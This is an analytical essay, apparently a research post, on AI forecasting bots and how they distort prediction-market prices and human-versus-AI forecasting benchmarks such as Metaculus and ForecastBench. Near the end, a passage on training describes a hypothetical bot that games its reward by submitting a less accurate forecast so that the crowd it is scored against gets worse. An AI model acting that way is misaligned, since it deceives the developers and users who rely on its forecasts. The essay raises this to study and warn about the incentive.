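Wealth reflects past accuracy, which may not help with a new kind of error. Suppose bots start with 60% of the wealth and people with 40%. They face a series of questions on which the bots forecast 70%, the people forecast 50%, and seven out of every ten events happen. On the next question, the bots all rely on the same outdated article and forecast 70%, while the people have seen the correction and forecast 30%.

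| Earlier questions | Bots' share of wealth | Price on the new question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 54 cents |
| 10 | 77% | 61 cents |
| 20 | 89% | 65 cents |
| 30 | 95% | 68 cents |

If 30% is the right answer, the price is 24 points too high with no earlier questions and 38 points too high after 30 earlier questions. The bots deserved the influence they gained on those questions, but that influence makes their shared mistake more damaging. They lose money if the event doesn't happen, but only after people have used the price as a forecast. After 20 questions, that loss would still leave them with 77% of the wealth. The rule also doesn't reduce the bots' influence because they are alike. Ten bots with the same forecasts all gain at the same rate, so the market rewards each of them as if it had reached its forecasts independently.

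People might add to the bots' influence by deferring to the price. Many bettors stake only a fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to mixing one's own belief with the market's. If the people in the original example stake half as much because they learn to trust the price, the price rises from 62 to 65 cents, although nobody's own estimate has changed.

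Real traders withdraw winnings and deposit new money, and most of them don't follow the Kelly criterion. Crane and Strumpf argue that prediction markets aren't averaging mechanisms, although their theoretical model also treats the price as an average belief weighted by dollars. Kiplinger's *Stop Betting on Prediction Markets* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 1.6 million Polymarket accounts, in which fewer than 2,000 accounts made 67% of the profits. If many of the most profitable accounts came to rely on similar models, a small group could have a large effect on prices.

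### A market made only of language models

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. Each copy started with $100. On each of 50 questions, the copies traded in random order for three rounds with an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and raises it as traders buy. Each copy saw the current price, chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was higher than the price, it bet a share of its money roughly equal to the difference. Winnings carried over to the next question, so successful copies gained influence.

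The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that trading made the answers worse. It is also unclear which market the 67.6% describes. In the text, the figure is for ten honest copies, but in a table it is for nine honest copies and one instructed to bet against the truth. A separate test with ten honest copies gave 68.0%. Markets of 5 to 40 copies scored between 66.0% and 69.6%, with no sign that adding copies helped.

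The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. Begin and colleagues scored each answer as right or wrong, so two random guessers would have a correlation of zero, and the measure avoids the main problem with Spiro's. They then compared models at different stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization, it learns to favour the answer that raters preferred in each pair.

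| Model | Training | Error correlation between copies | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pre-training only | 0.36 | 58.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.56 | 64.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | The same, plus preference optimization | 0.80 | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 | 67.9% |
| Tulu 3 70B | The same, plus preference optimization | 0.75 | 78.1% |

The accuracy figures appear to be for the models answering on their own, not for markets made up of them. Preference optimization made the copies' errors much more alike at both sizes, but it also made the models more accurate, especially the larger one. A correlation between copies of one model largely measures how consistently that model repeats its answers. That correlation is relevant if many traders use the same model, but it overstates how similar the errors of bots on different models would be.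 Across four model families, the average correlation was 0.40.

Begin and colleagues calculate that ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. They acknowledge that this number is only a proxy, because it describes the copies' right and wrong answers and nobody has derived it from how prices form. As a check, they point out that both the number and market accuracy barely changed between 5 and 40 copies. This is consistent with the measure, but the accuracy figures are too noisy to test it properly.

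The simulation can't show whether a real market would correct the shared errors, since it had no human traders and nobody with different information who could profit from betting against the copies. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, so shared mistakes were likely. The questions had fixed answers, and no news arrived during trading. A better test would give people, or bots with different evidence, a small share of the money and measure how far they moved the price.

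### What AI forecasters have earned

Even a trader who is certain that a market price is wrong may find almost nobody to trade with. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a simulated $100,000 portfolio based on real offers on Kalshi. The company's AI forecast 153 Kalshi markets in February 2026 and found 24 worth trading, but FutureSearch could have invested only about half the money at acceptable prices. The AI disagreed most with the market over whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. Its forecast was 45%, while the market price implied 6%, but there were only $60 worth of suitable offers.

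The Hindustan Times reported in September that FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000. The newspaper describes this as betting, but it is unclear whether the company had moved from simulated to real trades. A 6% gain is also weak evidence of skill, because luck alone could easily have produced a gain or loss of 10% if FutureSearch had held a portfolio like February's until every contract resolved.

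The other widely reported result is much larger. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The Hindustan Times called this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. South Park Commons, an investor in Preseen, says Summer made the money before the company existed. None of these accounts lists the trades or states how many decisions he left to the AI.

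In a fair game, no betting strategy could give someone a better than 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million. A trader chosen in advance would therefore be unlikely to do this by luck. But reporters chose this trader from Kalshi's very large number of users because he had won. His company's strong tournament results make skill the more plausible explanation, though they don't show how much of the gain came from skill.

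In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder with these winnings says he couldn't repeat them, because Kalshi has a limited amount of easy money and his AI has already taken it. He also mentions competition from people with similar AIs. This fits the self-correction argument, since the bots are correcting other traders' errors, but it doesn't show who would correct an error that the bots share.

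### Why profit says little about independence

A bot that consistently makes money has an edge over the prices at which it trades, but its forecasts could still be almost identical to those of every other bot. If ten similar bots all see that a 62-cent contract is worth 70 cents, each can profit by buying it from someone who disagrees. A bot can also profit without making its own forecast, by copying a more accurate price from another market. FutureSearch's forecaster isn't fully independent of the crowd either, since FutureSearch assigns one of its six research agents to look up other forecasters' predictions and prediction market prices.

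Profits also shrink as similar bots come to hold more of the market's wealth. In the Kelly example, the bots profit because the price of 62 cents is below their forecast of 70%. As their share of the wealth approaches 100%, the price approaches 70 cents and their profits approach zero. Low profits could mean that the price has become accurate, or only that it matches the bots' forecast.

Some trading profits don't depend on forecasts. If Yes costs 45 cents and No costs 52 cents, a program can buy both for 97 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from this kind of trade, called arbitrage, on Polymarket during the study period. Arbitrage keeps prices consistent, but it adds almost no information about the event. Prices of 70 cents for Yes and 30 cents for No are consistent even if the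 true chance of Yes is 50%.

Arbitrage can also carry an error from one market to another. If bots push a price too high on Polymarket, arbitrage programs may buy the same contract on Kalshi and sell it on Polymarket until the two prices nearly match. A researcher who sees both markets at around 65 cents then has little more evidence than one market would give. Fast trading programs also produce so much of the trading volume that high volume isn't a sign of many independent opinions.

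Other bots trade on their own judgment of the event. FutureSearch's guide describes collecting questions and their current prices, having the AI research each question and give a probability, then looking for large gaps between the probability and the price. These trades can bring new information into the price, but they can also bring in a shared error, because FutureSearch sells the same forecaster to anyone, for as little as 9 to 20 cents per question in large batches. A hundred customers could each place bets based on essentially the same forecast. The company advises customers to research the most promising markets further themselves instead of automating every trade, which gives them a chance to catch the AI's mistakes before they bet.

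## What does beating a partly automated crowd show?

A bot's result against a crowd is the difference between its score and the crowd's. Bots in the crowd change the crowd's score, and if they resemble the bot being tested, they also pull the crowd's forecast towards that bot's. The same lead can therefore mean different things depending on who was in the crowd.

### The error of a mixed benchmark

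The earlier formula for a mixed crowd can be rewritten for this purpose. Bots again have a fraction b of the weight. If the people's own aggregate misses the true probability by h on a question and the bots' consensus misses it by m, the mixture misses by (1 − b)h + bm, and its mean squared error, A, is:

A = (1 − b)²H + b²M + 2b(1 − b)C

Here H is the average of h², M is the average of m², and C is the average of h × m. C is large when people and bots make the same mistakes and close to zero when their mistakes are unrelated. Unlike the variances in the earlier formula, H and M include any constant bias.

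Nobody observes the true probability p, but Brier scores still show differences in these errors. A forecast's expected Brier score is its squared error relative to p, plus p(1 − p), which is the same for everyone who answers the question. If the bots' squared error is 0.010 lower than the people's, their expected Brier score is also 0.010 lower.

### Three crowds that are half bots

In the first crowd, the people's error, H, is 0.020 and the bots' error, M, is 0.010, so their typical misses are about 14 and 10 percentage points. C is 0.008, so people and bots share many of their mistakes. With b at 0.5, the mixed crowd's error is 0.25 × 0.020 + 0.25 × 0.010 + 0.5 × 0.008, or 0.0115. The bots' error is 0.010 lower than the people's but only 0.0015 lower than the mixed crowd's. Someone who mistook this crowd for a human one would think the bots were barely better than people.

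Most of the lead disappears because half of the benchmark is the bots' own forecast. If people's errors were always a fixed multiple of the bots', none would cancel, and the lead would still be only 0.0046. The lead falls further because some of the two groups' errors do cancel, which makes the mixture harder to beat.

The smaller lead is also much harder to detect. If every event had a true probability near 50%, a researcher would need roughly 1,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the lead of 0.010, and roughly 12,000 for the lead of 0.0015. Metaculus's seasonal bot tournaments have 300 to 500 questions.

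In the second crowd, people and bots are as accurate as before, but C is only 0.002. The mixed crowd's error falls to 0.0085, which is lower than either group's. The bots' error is still 0.010 lower than the people's, but it is now 0.0015 higher than the benchmark's because the bots' own forecasts have improved the crowd so much. This crowd produces the most accurate forecast of the three, but using it as a human benchmark would wrongly suggest that people are more accurate than the bots.

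The third crowd has weak bots. H is 0.010, M is 0.030 and C is 0.012, so the mixture's error is 0.016. A new bot then enters with an error of 0.013, which is 0.003 higher than the people's error and 0.003 lower than the mixed crowd's. Its developer could truthfully announce that it had beaten the crowd, and readers would wrongly infer that it forecasts better than people do.

A crowd like the third one is plausible if a platform includes every bot that signs up, because the quality of the bots' consensus depends heavily on which bots are in it. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a combined forecast from the ten best bots in Metaculus's summer tournament scored −0.26 against the platform's paid experts, while a combined forecast from all 274 bots scored −12.08.

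The next table shows the measured lead at other bot shares. Negative numbers mean that the bot or consensus scores worse than the crowd.

| Bots' share of the weight | Good bots, similar errors to people's: lead of the consensus | Good bots, different errors: lead of the consensus | Weak bots: lead of the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | −0.0030 |
| 25% | 0.0049 | 0.0026 | −0.0010 |
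| 50% | 0.0015 | −0.0015 | 0.0030 |
| 75% | −0.0001 | −0.0024 | 0.0090 |
| 90% | −0.0003 | −0.0013 | 0.0136 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.0170 |

### Why a typical bot's lead disappears

Subtracting M from A gives the lead of the bots' consensus over the mixed crowd:

(1 − b) × [(1 − b)H + 2bC − (1 + b)M]

The factor of 1 − b goes to zero as b approaches 1, because the benchmark becomes the consensus itself. A typical bot forecasts close to the consensus, so its lead also ends up near zero. The lead is usually slightly negative, since the consensus averages out the bot's individual errors.

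This happens whether the bots are good or bad. The weak bots in the third crowd trail the people by 0.020, but they trail the crowd by only 0.014 when they have half the weight and by 0.003 when they have 90% of it. On a chart of bots against the crowd, they would seem to be catching up even though their forecasts had not improved.

If the aggregate is a median, the lead can reach zero much sooner, as it did for the two bots that joined Alex, Bailey and Cedar.

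The comparison is still useful. A company deciding whether to buy a bot's forecasts or use a market price for free wants to know which is more accurate, regardless of who made the price. The bot's score against the mixed crowd shows this correctly and fails only as a measure of how the bot compares with people.

### The moving zero of the peer score

A peer score compares a forecaster with the average score of the other participants, so bots among them change the baseline. Suppose a forecaster says 80%, everyone else says 60%, and the event happens. The forecaster's peer score is 100 × (ln 0.80 − ln 0.60), or 28.77. If half of the others are instead bots that say 78%, the same forecast scores 15.65.

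| The rest of the field | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score if 80% is the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 60% | +28.8 | −69.3 | +9.2 |
| Half at 60%, half at 78% | +15.7 | −39.4 | +4.6 |
| All at 78% | +2.5 | −9.5 | +0.1 |

The forecaster's skill is the same in every row, but the average score halves when half the field nearly matches the forecast and falls almost to zero when the whole field does.

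Bots in the field affect the peer score differently from a score against the aggregate. The peer score scores each forecast separately and then averages the scores, so people's and bots' errors can't cancel. If the typical bot outscores the typical person, its peer score shrinks in proportion as the human share of the field falls, but it stays positive. The second crowd's reversal, in which good bots fall below the benchmark, therefore can't happen with the peer score.

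Rankings are even more robust. When everyone answers the same questions, a change in the field shifts all their scores by essentially the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Under that condition, an AI that finishes first in the Metaculus Cup has outscored the human entrants regardless of what the other bots did. In practice, however, most entrants skip many of the questions.

### Comparing scores from different years

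A bot that forecasts equally well every year will get lower peer scores if its competitors improve. An average of 10 points in 2026 may represent more skill than an average of 15 in 2024, but the scores alone can't show how much more.

Two peer scores may have different zeros even when they come from the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported an average peer score of 11.3 for its GPT-5.1 bot and 18.9 for the tournament winner, GreeneiBot2. The first score comes from a ranking of Metaculus's own bots against each other and the second from the full tournament, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap between the two bots. Metaculus's continuing leaderboard of models partly avoids this problem by fixing the skill of one old model, GPT-4o, at zero.

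The aggregate's peer score can change too. Metaculus has put the Community Prediction's average peer score at 12.9. The score is positive because disagreement among forecasters lets the aggregate score better than its average member. If forecasters start consulting the same chatbot and agree more, that gap will narrow. A bot that scored 12.9 both before and after this change would then have gone from matching the crowd to beating it.

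Such shifts can also happen without bots. ForecastBench, a public benchmark of language models, converts Brier scores into an index on which higher is better. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, the published index score for human experts on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, even though the experts had made their forecasts two years earlier. The score fell because newer questions had changed a constant in the conversion.

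Projections of when AI will overtake people have the same problems. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, fitted a straight line to past ForecastBench results and projected that AI would match the human experts in November 2026. A later estimate was March 2027. Switching from the Brier score to the index moved that to May 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* attributes this shift to the change of scale alone, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. If bots also gradually enter the human benchmark, the score that AI has to match will change too.

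### ForecastBench and the parity claim

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably caught up with its human benchmark of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI system came from Cassi AI. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the tests for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind gave values between 0.14 and 0.16. The tests didn't detect a difference, but this is weaker than showing that there is none. The Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

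Half of the questions in each round, such as whether an inflation measure will rise, come from templates applied to data series. The other half, called "market questions", come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Cassi's system was the first AI system to also rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

The human forecasts came from 39 superforecasters, with no bots among them. They answered the questions once, in July 2024, and the Institute has reused their results since. However, the questions came with the current market prices, and Dominus found superforecasters citing these prices in their reasoning. Bots that traded on those markets could therefore have influenced the forecasts, as could chatbots that superforecasters consulted. Both influences were probably small in mid-2024, when language models were much worse at forecasting.

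ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty by scoring each market question relative to the market's own accuracy. It therefore measures the superforecasters against prices from 2024 and the newest AI systems against prices from 2026. Bots can trade on Manifold and Polymarket and had more opportunity to affect the 2026 prices, but nobody has measured how much they changed prices between those years.

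Even a small effect would matter. By Dominus's calculation, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's on the 57 questions that had resolved, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's system was 0.0220 better than the market on its own questions, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. This gives Cassi an apparent lead of 0.0047 over the superforecasters. The real lead would be twice that if bots had improved the later prices by 0.0047, and zero if they had made the prices worse by the same amount. In the first of the three crowds above, adding bots changed the error by 0.0085.

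The other half of the benchmark doesn't have this problem, because its questions are made from data series and have no market price. Seventeen systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions. The evidence for parity therefore doesn't come entirely from market questions, although language models are well suited to looking up data and calculating base rates.

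Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and did little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute also warns that its own comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The July result is good evidence that the best AI systems perform about as well as individual superforecasters did in 2024, but weaker evidence about how they compare with a team of superforecasters working today.

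### Copying the benchmark

ForecastBench gives entrants in its main competition the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. In 2025, GPT-4.5 ranked first on market questions, ahead of newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. A forecaster that copies a market price will be about as accurate as that price, whether people or bots set it.

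Dominus calculated that submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where a constant 50% forecast scores 50. The benchmark's own basic models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The models evidently got most of their accuracy from the price, and their own adjustments to it made their forecasts slightly worse.

Of 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the price in their prompts, and none scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price in uncorrected tests (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively). Dominus argues that an uncorrected test is appropriate for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's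 system because of its high score on the same leaderboard, so selection still biases its p-value downward.

These results show that few AI systems improve on a market price, but not how the systems compare with the people in those markets. A system could fail to beat the price because it forecasts badly, as most of the 442 probably did, or because other bots had already put the same information into the price.

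### The Community Prediction as a human baseline

In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI models could overtake its community by April and its paid experts by mid-2027. By May, the models were close to catching the community.

On questions with the default setting, this baseline excludes bot accounts, but it could include forecasts that people copied from chatbots. If people with a quarter of the weight copied their forecasts, and the numbers were otherwise those of the first crowd, a true AI lead of 0.010 would appear as 0.0049. A chart might then show AI models just ahead of the community when they were well ahead of its unassisted members.

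The opposite mistake is also possible. If many people copied a weak chatbot, a good bot could overtake the Community Prediction while forecasting worse than those people would have unaided. No one knows how many Metaculus users copy chatbots or which models they use, so even if every score is correct, we can't use this chart to date precisely when bots overtake unaided people.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" and gives ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as examples. The ForecastBench claim depends on comparing forecasts made about two years apart. In the Cup, people and AI answered questions during the same months and an AI came first, but the result ranks individual entrants in a single season. Telling the Future calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Neither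 example compares AI with a crowd of unassisted people on the same questions.

### Benchmarks that use market prices

Bots could have influenced any recent price on Polymarket or Kalshi, including bots from companies whose forecasters researchers might want to test. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes FutureSearch's bets on Kalshi. If FutureSearch later beats a Kalshi price, that price may partly reflect its own earlier forecasts.

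How much this matters depends on how a benchmark uses the market price. ProphetArena takes its questions from prediction markets, but its default metric is the Brier score, according to its *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*. The Brier score depends only on the model's forecast and the outcome, so bots in the market can't distort it directly. They would affect only claims that a model had beaten the market, or the forecasts of a model that had seen the price.

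Stair AI (2026), a company that makes auditing tools for AI agents, relied on the price more directly. It had 56 AI agents bet on Polymarket during the 39 days of the football World Cup and scored them partly on whether they beat the market's closing price. In sports betting, this usually means buying at a better price than the last one before the match. The test assumes that the closing price is the best available estimate of the true chance.

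Similar agents can pass this test by trading one after another. Suppose ten of them make the same mistake about a team whose true chance is 50%, and their purchases push the price from 50 to 55 cents. All but the last bought below the closing price and seem to have spotted something early, although none of them could expect a profit at the price they paid. 56 agents would probably move the price very little in a heavily traded World Cup market, but they could move it substantially on a thinly traded political question.

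Another test shows why a tie with a market is hard to interpret. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times exercise that compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, using past meetings since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market. Its explanation for one forecast included the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and its explanation for another listed Polymarket among its starting points. A system that largely repeats the market's forecasts will be about as accurate as the market, so the result doesn't show how well the system would forecast without them.

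Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat both the market and the AI on the September 2025 decision, because they were certain of a rate cut while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The more confident forecaster always scores better when the event happens, so one meeting can't show that the extra confidence was justified.

### Tuning a bot towards the crowd

Developers can also use the crowd's forecast as a target while they build a bot. In 2025 Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, wrote a program that searched for better prompts by testing each one against the Community Prediction. He scored forecasts as if the Community Prediction were the true probability. This makes the Community Prediction a "perfect predictor" by definition, as he points out, and no bot can beat it on that measure.

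Scoring a bot against the crowd's forecast penalises it for being right when the crowd is wrong. Suppose the crowd forecasts 60% and the true chance is 80%. A bot that forecasts 80% would then score about 10 points worse than one that forecasts 60%, on the logarithmic scale used for peer scores. It would score about 9 points better on average if both were scored against real outcomes.

In the first tests, Wilson found that tuned prompts brought significant improvements for the small model GPT-4.1-nano, moderate ones for GPT-4.1 and none for DeepSeek-R1. The tuned prompts seemed to work on other OpenAI models but not on Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1. However, in the live test of about 350 questions, GPT-4.1 scored +2.76 points per question with the tuned prompt, compared with +4.71 with the original.

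Metaculus lists several untested explanations. The Community Predictions used for tuning may have been out of date, which would have taught the bot to ignore recent news. Tuning may have made the prompt better for predicting people's opinions than for predicting events. Wilson tuned the prompt on single forecasts, while the live bots combined several forecasts. The tuning questions may also have differed from the live ones.

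The gap between the two prompts could also be due to chance. In spring 2026, a comparable Metaculus bot's average score over 297 questions had a margin of error of nearly 4 points, about twice that gap. The margin of error for the difference between two similar bots should be smaller, but Metaculus's summary doesn't include it.

A later result points the other way. A GPT-4.1 bot with "optimized-prompt" in its name came seventh among the 65 bots that Metaculus ranked in spring 2026. It averaged 6.8 points and finished ahead of bots based on Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. Metaculus describes all 65 as using the same prompt, but this one's name suggests it was an exception. If it used the prompt from Wilson's experiment, tuning towards the crowd did not prevent a good result. No GPT-4.1 bot with the ordinary prompt made the top twelve.

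Metaculus's survey of bot makers after the autumn 2025 tournament is also inconclusive. Among the winners, those who evaluated their bots against the Community Prediction tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.32, p = 0.08), but comparing winners with everyone else showed no such pattern. The evidence supports the conclusion that closeness to the crowd is an unreliable guide to live accuracy, but not that tuning for it generally does harm.

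The consequences for training depend on how a developer turns the crowd's forecast into a reward. If the reward is closeness to the crowd, the best policy is to copy the crowd's forecast, errors included, and in a mixed crowd some of those errors come from other bots. If the trained bots then join the crowd, they reinforce those errors for the next generation. It is much safer to reward the bot for how much better it scores than the crowd on the actual outcome. As long as the bot can't influence the crowd, subtracting the crowd's score changes the size of the reward but not which forecast earns the most. Once the bot's own forecasts are part of the crowd, it can also gain by making the crowd worse. Suppose the bot has half the weight, estimates the chance at 50%, and can predict that the people in the crowd will forecast 80%. An honest forecast gives it an expected lead of 0.0225 in Brier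 score. If it forecasts 60% instead, the crowd's forecast rises from 65% to 70% and the expected lead grows to 0.030, so training would favour the less accurate forecast. The incentive is small when the bot's weight is small, but it disappears completely only if the developer removes the bot's forecasts from the benchmark.

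## How can a human benchmark be kept?

A platform can remove a bot's forecasts from its benchmark only if it knows which forecasts came from bots. The cheapest methods rely on bot makers to declare their bots. Other methods use a small paid crowd of known people, or no current human crowd.

### Separate aggregates for people and bots

If every bot account has a label, a platform can calculate one aggregate from people's forecasts and another from all forecasts. For Alex, Bailey and Cedar, the human aggregate would be 60%, and the aggregate including the two bots would be 75%. Metaculus can already calculate both, although it leaves bots out by default. The calculation takes almost no extra work because the platform stores every forecast.

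Calculating separate aggregates for humans and bots doesn't make their forecasts independent, because each group can see and copy the other's. If, while a question is open, the site shows a 75% aggregate that includes bots, a human forecaster may see it and move from 60% to 70%. That can raise the human aggregate, even though it includes no bots. A clean comparison needs a record of both groups' forecasts from before either group could see the other's.

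Labelling bots is less useful on a market, because people trade in response to the bots' orders. Deleting those orders afterwards wouldn't reveal the price people would have reached alone. A researcher who wants a human benchmark for a market question has to ask a separate group of people.

### Hiding forecasts until a question closes

Metaculus has taken such snapshots since 2024. That year, it gave the bots questions from its human Quarterly Cup before the Community Prediction became public, and counted only the forecasts in place at that moment. In a private tournament in spring 2026, the Pros had three days to forecast each question. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, and neither group could see the other's forecasts.

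This design gives readers no forecast while the question is open. It also measures a single short burst of work. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which forecasters update and everyone's forecasts appear on an open dashboard. Bots could then copy the human forecasts as they appeared, unless the organisers published them after a delay.

Even if one site hides its forecasts, answers to similar questions may also be available elsewhere. Metaculus therefore favoured questions that other sites had not asked. It gave a question half its original weight the first time it was repeated and a third the second time, partly because bots could look up the earlier forecasts. Even with these measures, people and bots can still share errors because they read the same news or consult the same models.

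### Paying a panel of experts

The Pro panel is probably the best human benchmark now in use. Metaculus chooses its Pros for their accuracy on the site and for explaining their forecasts clearly. In spring 2026, it gave ten Pros questions drawn at random from the bot tournament, and 99 of these questions counted. On yes/no questions, it compared the Pros' median with the median of ten leading bots. It chose those bots by their results on the tournament's other questions, so that no bot could join the team through good luck on the test.

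Luck has a large effect in contests of this size. Partway through the first tournament, a simple Metaculus bot ranked 40th among the bots but had the best score against the Pros. It had given "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, and lost 383 points when "Rockstar" won. The Pros had not answered that question, so the loss counted only in the ranking among bots.

The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season with a published interval. Zero would be parity with the Pros.

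| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

On a yes/no question, the bots would score −20 if they gave 49% to an outcome to which the Pros gave 60%, and −1.25 if they gave it 59.3%. The two intervals together imply that the bots gained roughly 10 to 28 points between the last two rows, which is too much to put down to chance. The earlier rows don't form a clear trend, partly because the 2024 tournaments had only yes/no questions, and Metaculus notes that the Pros' lead tends to be larger on other types. In Wilson's results for the summer 2026 season, the ten best bots scored −0.26.

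The interval for the spring result runs from a Pro lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2, so the result doesn't establish that the Pros were better or that the teams were equal. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it would take four times as many, or about 400. Even then, an average of −1.25 would have an interval from about −3.1 to 0.6, which still includes zero. Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points.

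At 100 questions every four months, the panel would take 16 months to answer 400 and more than five years to answer 1,650. By then the bots would be very different. Giving the Pros every question in a tournament would speed this up, but the spring tournament had only 297 that counted. Adding near-duplicate questions wouldn't help much. Metaculus once asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a particular mpox strain, and the answers largely depended on whether the disease spread at all.

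The number of questions needed also depends on how much the scores vary. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 18 points in spring 2026, down from 42 in the second quarter of 2025. If the standard deviation had stayed at 42, Metaculus would have needed about 500 questions to get an interval as narrow as the one it got from 99.

Metaculus doesn't state what it pays the Pros. Astral Codex Ten says that hiring a team of superforecasters to work on a problem would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The ten Pros together made 984 forecasts in spring 2026. If each forecast took half an hour, which is only a guess, they worked about 490 hours, and 400 questions would take about 2,000 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, the spring forecasts would cost about $25,000 and 400 questions about $100,000. The season's prize pool for bot makers was $50,000.

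Five Pros could answer 200 questions for the same money as ten Pros answering 100. This would narrow the interval by about 30% if the scores varied as much as before, but five Pros would be a weaker benchmark than ten. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* raises this trade-off between a crowd's size and skill on a fixed budget, and its author had never seen good data on it.

The panel's result also depends on the mix of question types and on how forecasts are entered. The bot team scored −2.51 on yes/no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice ones, but +3.47 on numerical ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are small, but a tournament with more numerical questions might have favoured the bots. Their software can also give bots an advantage unrelated to forecasting. On some numerical questions where only whole numbers were possible, bots put all their probability on the whole numbers,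 which people could hardly do by clicking on a chart. Metaculus converts such questions to another format when it discovers this.

The two teams were almost level on the shared questions, but nine of the ten Pros individually ranked above every bot. The ranking used total scores, which penalised bots for missing questions. GreeneiBot2 answered 94 of the 99 and averaged 20.5 points, almost the same as the ninth Pro's 20.6. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because a ranking of many individuals is more likely to misplace someone by chance.

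### Carrying an old human result forward

ForecastBench reuses one human result instead of paying for a new panel each season. In the original comparison, people and models answered the same questions. On 498 questions, the Brier scores were 0.096 for the superforecasters' median, 0.121 for the public's median and 0.122 for the best model, according to *ForecastBench* (2025), a conference presentation. Newer models have answered newer questions, and the latest had none in common with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

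The benchmark therefore has to estimate how hard each question was. For market questions in the main competition, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. For questions made from data series, it uses two-way fixed effects, which treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question. Models that answered both older and newer questions make it possible to compare scores across the two sets.

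Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 in 2024 and an older model scored 0.14 on the same questions. On new questions, the older model scores 0.17 and a new model scores 0.12. The new questions seem to be harder by 0.03, so the superforecasters would have scored about 0.13 on them, and the new model is ahead by 0.01. But a model also gets worse as its training data ages. If ageing caused 0.01 of the older model's decline, the new questions are only 0.02 harder, and the superforecasters would have scored about 0.12, the same as the new model.

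Dominus explains that the Institute reduces this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. No single model can then connect questions from mid-2024 with questions from mid-2026, so the comparison has to go through a series of models, and each step adds some error. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls the comparison "extrapolated, not head-to-head", though it credits the adjustment as a serious attempt to bridge the gap.

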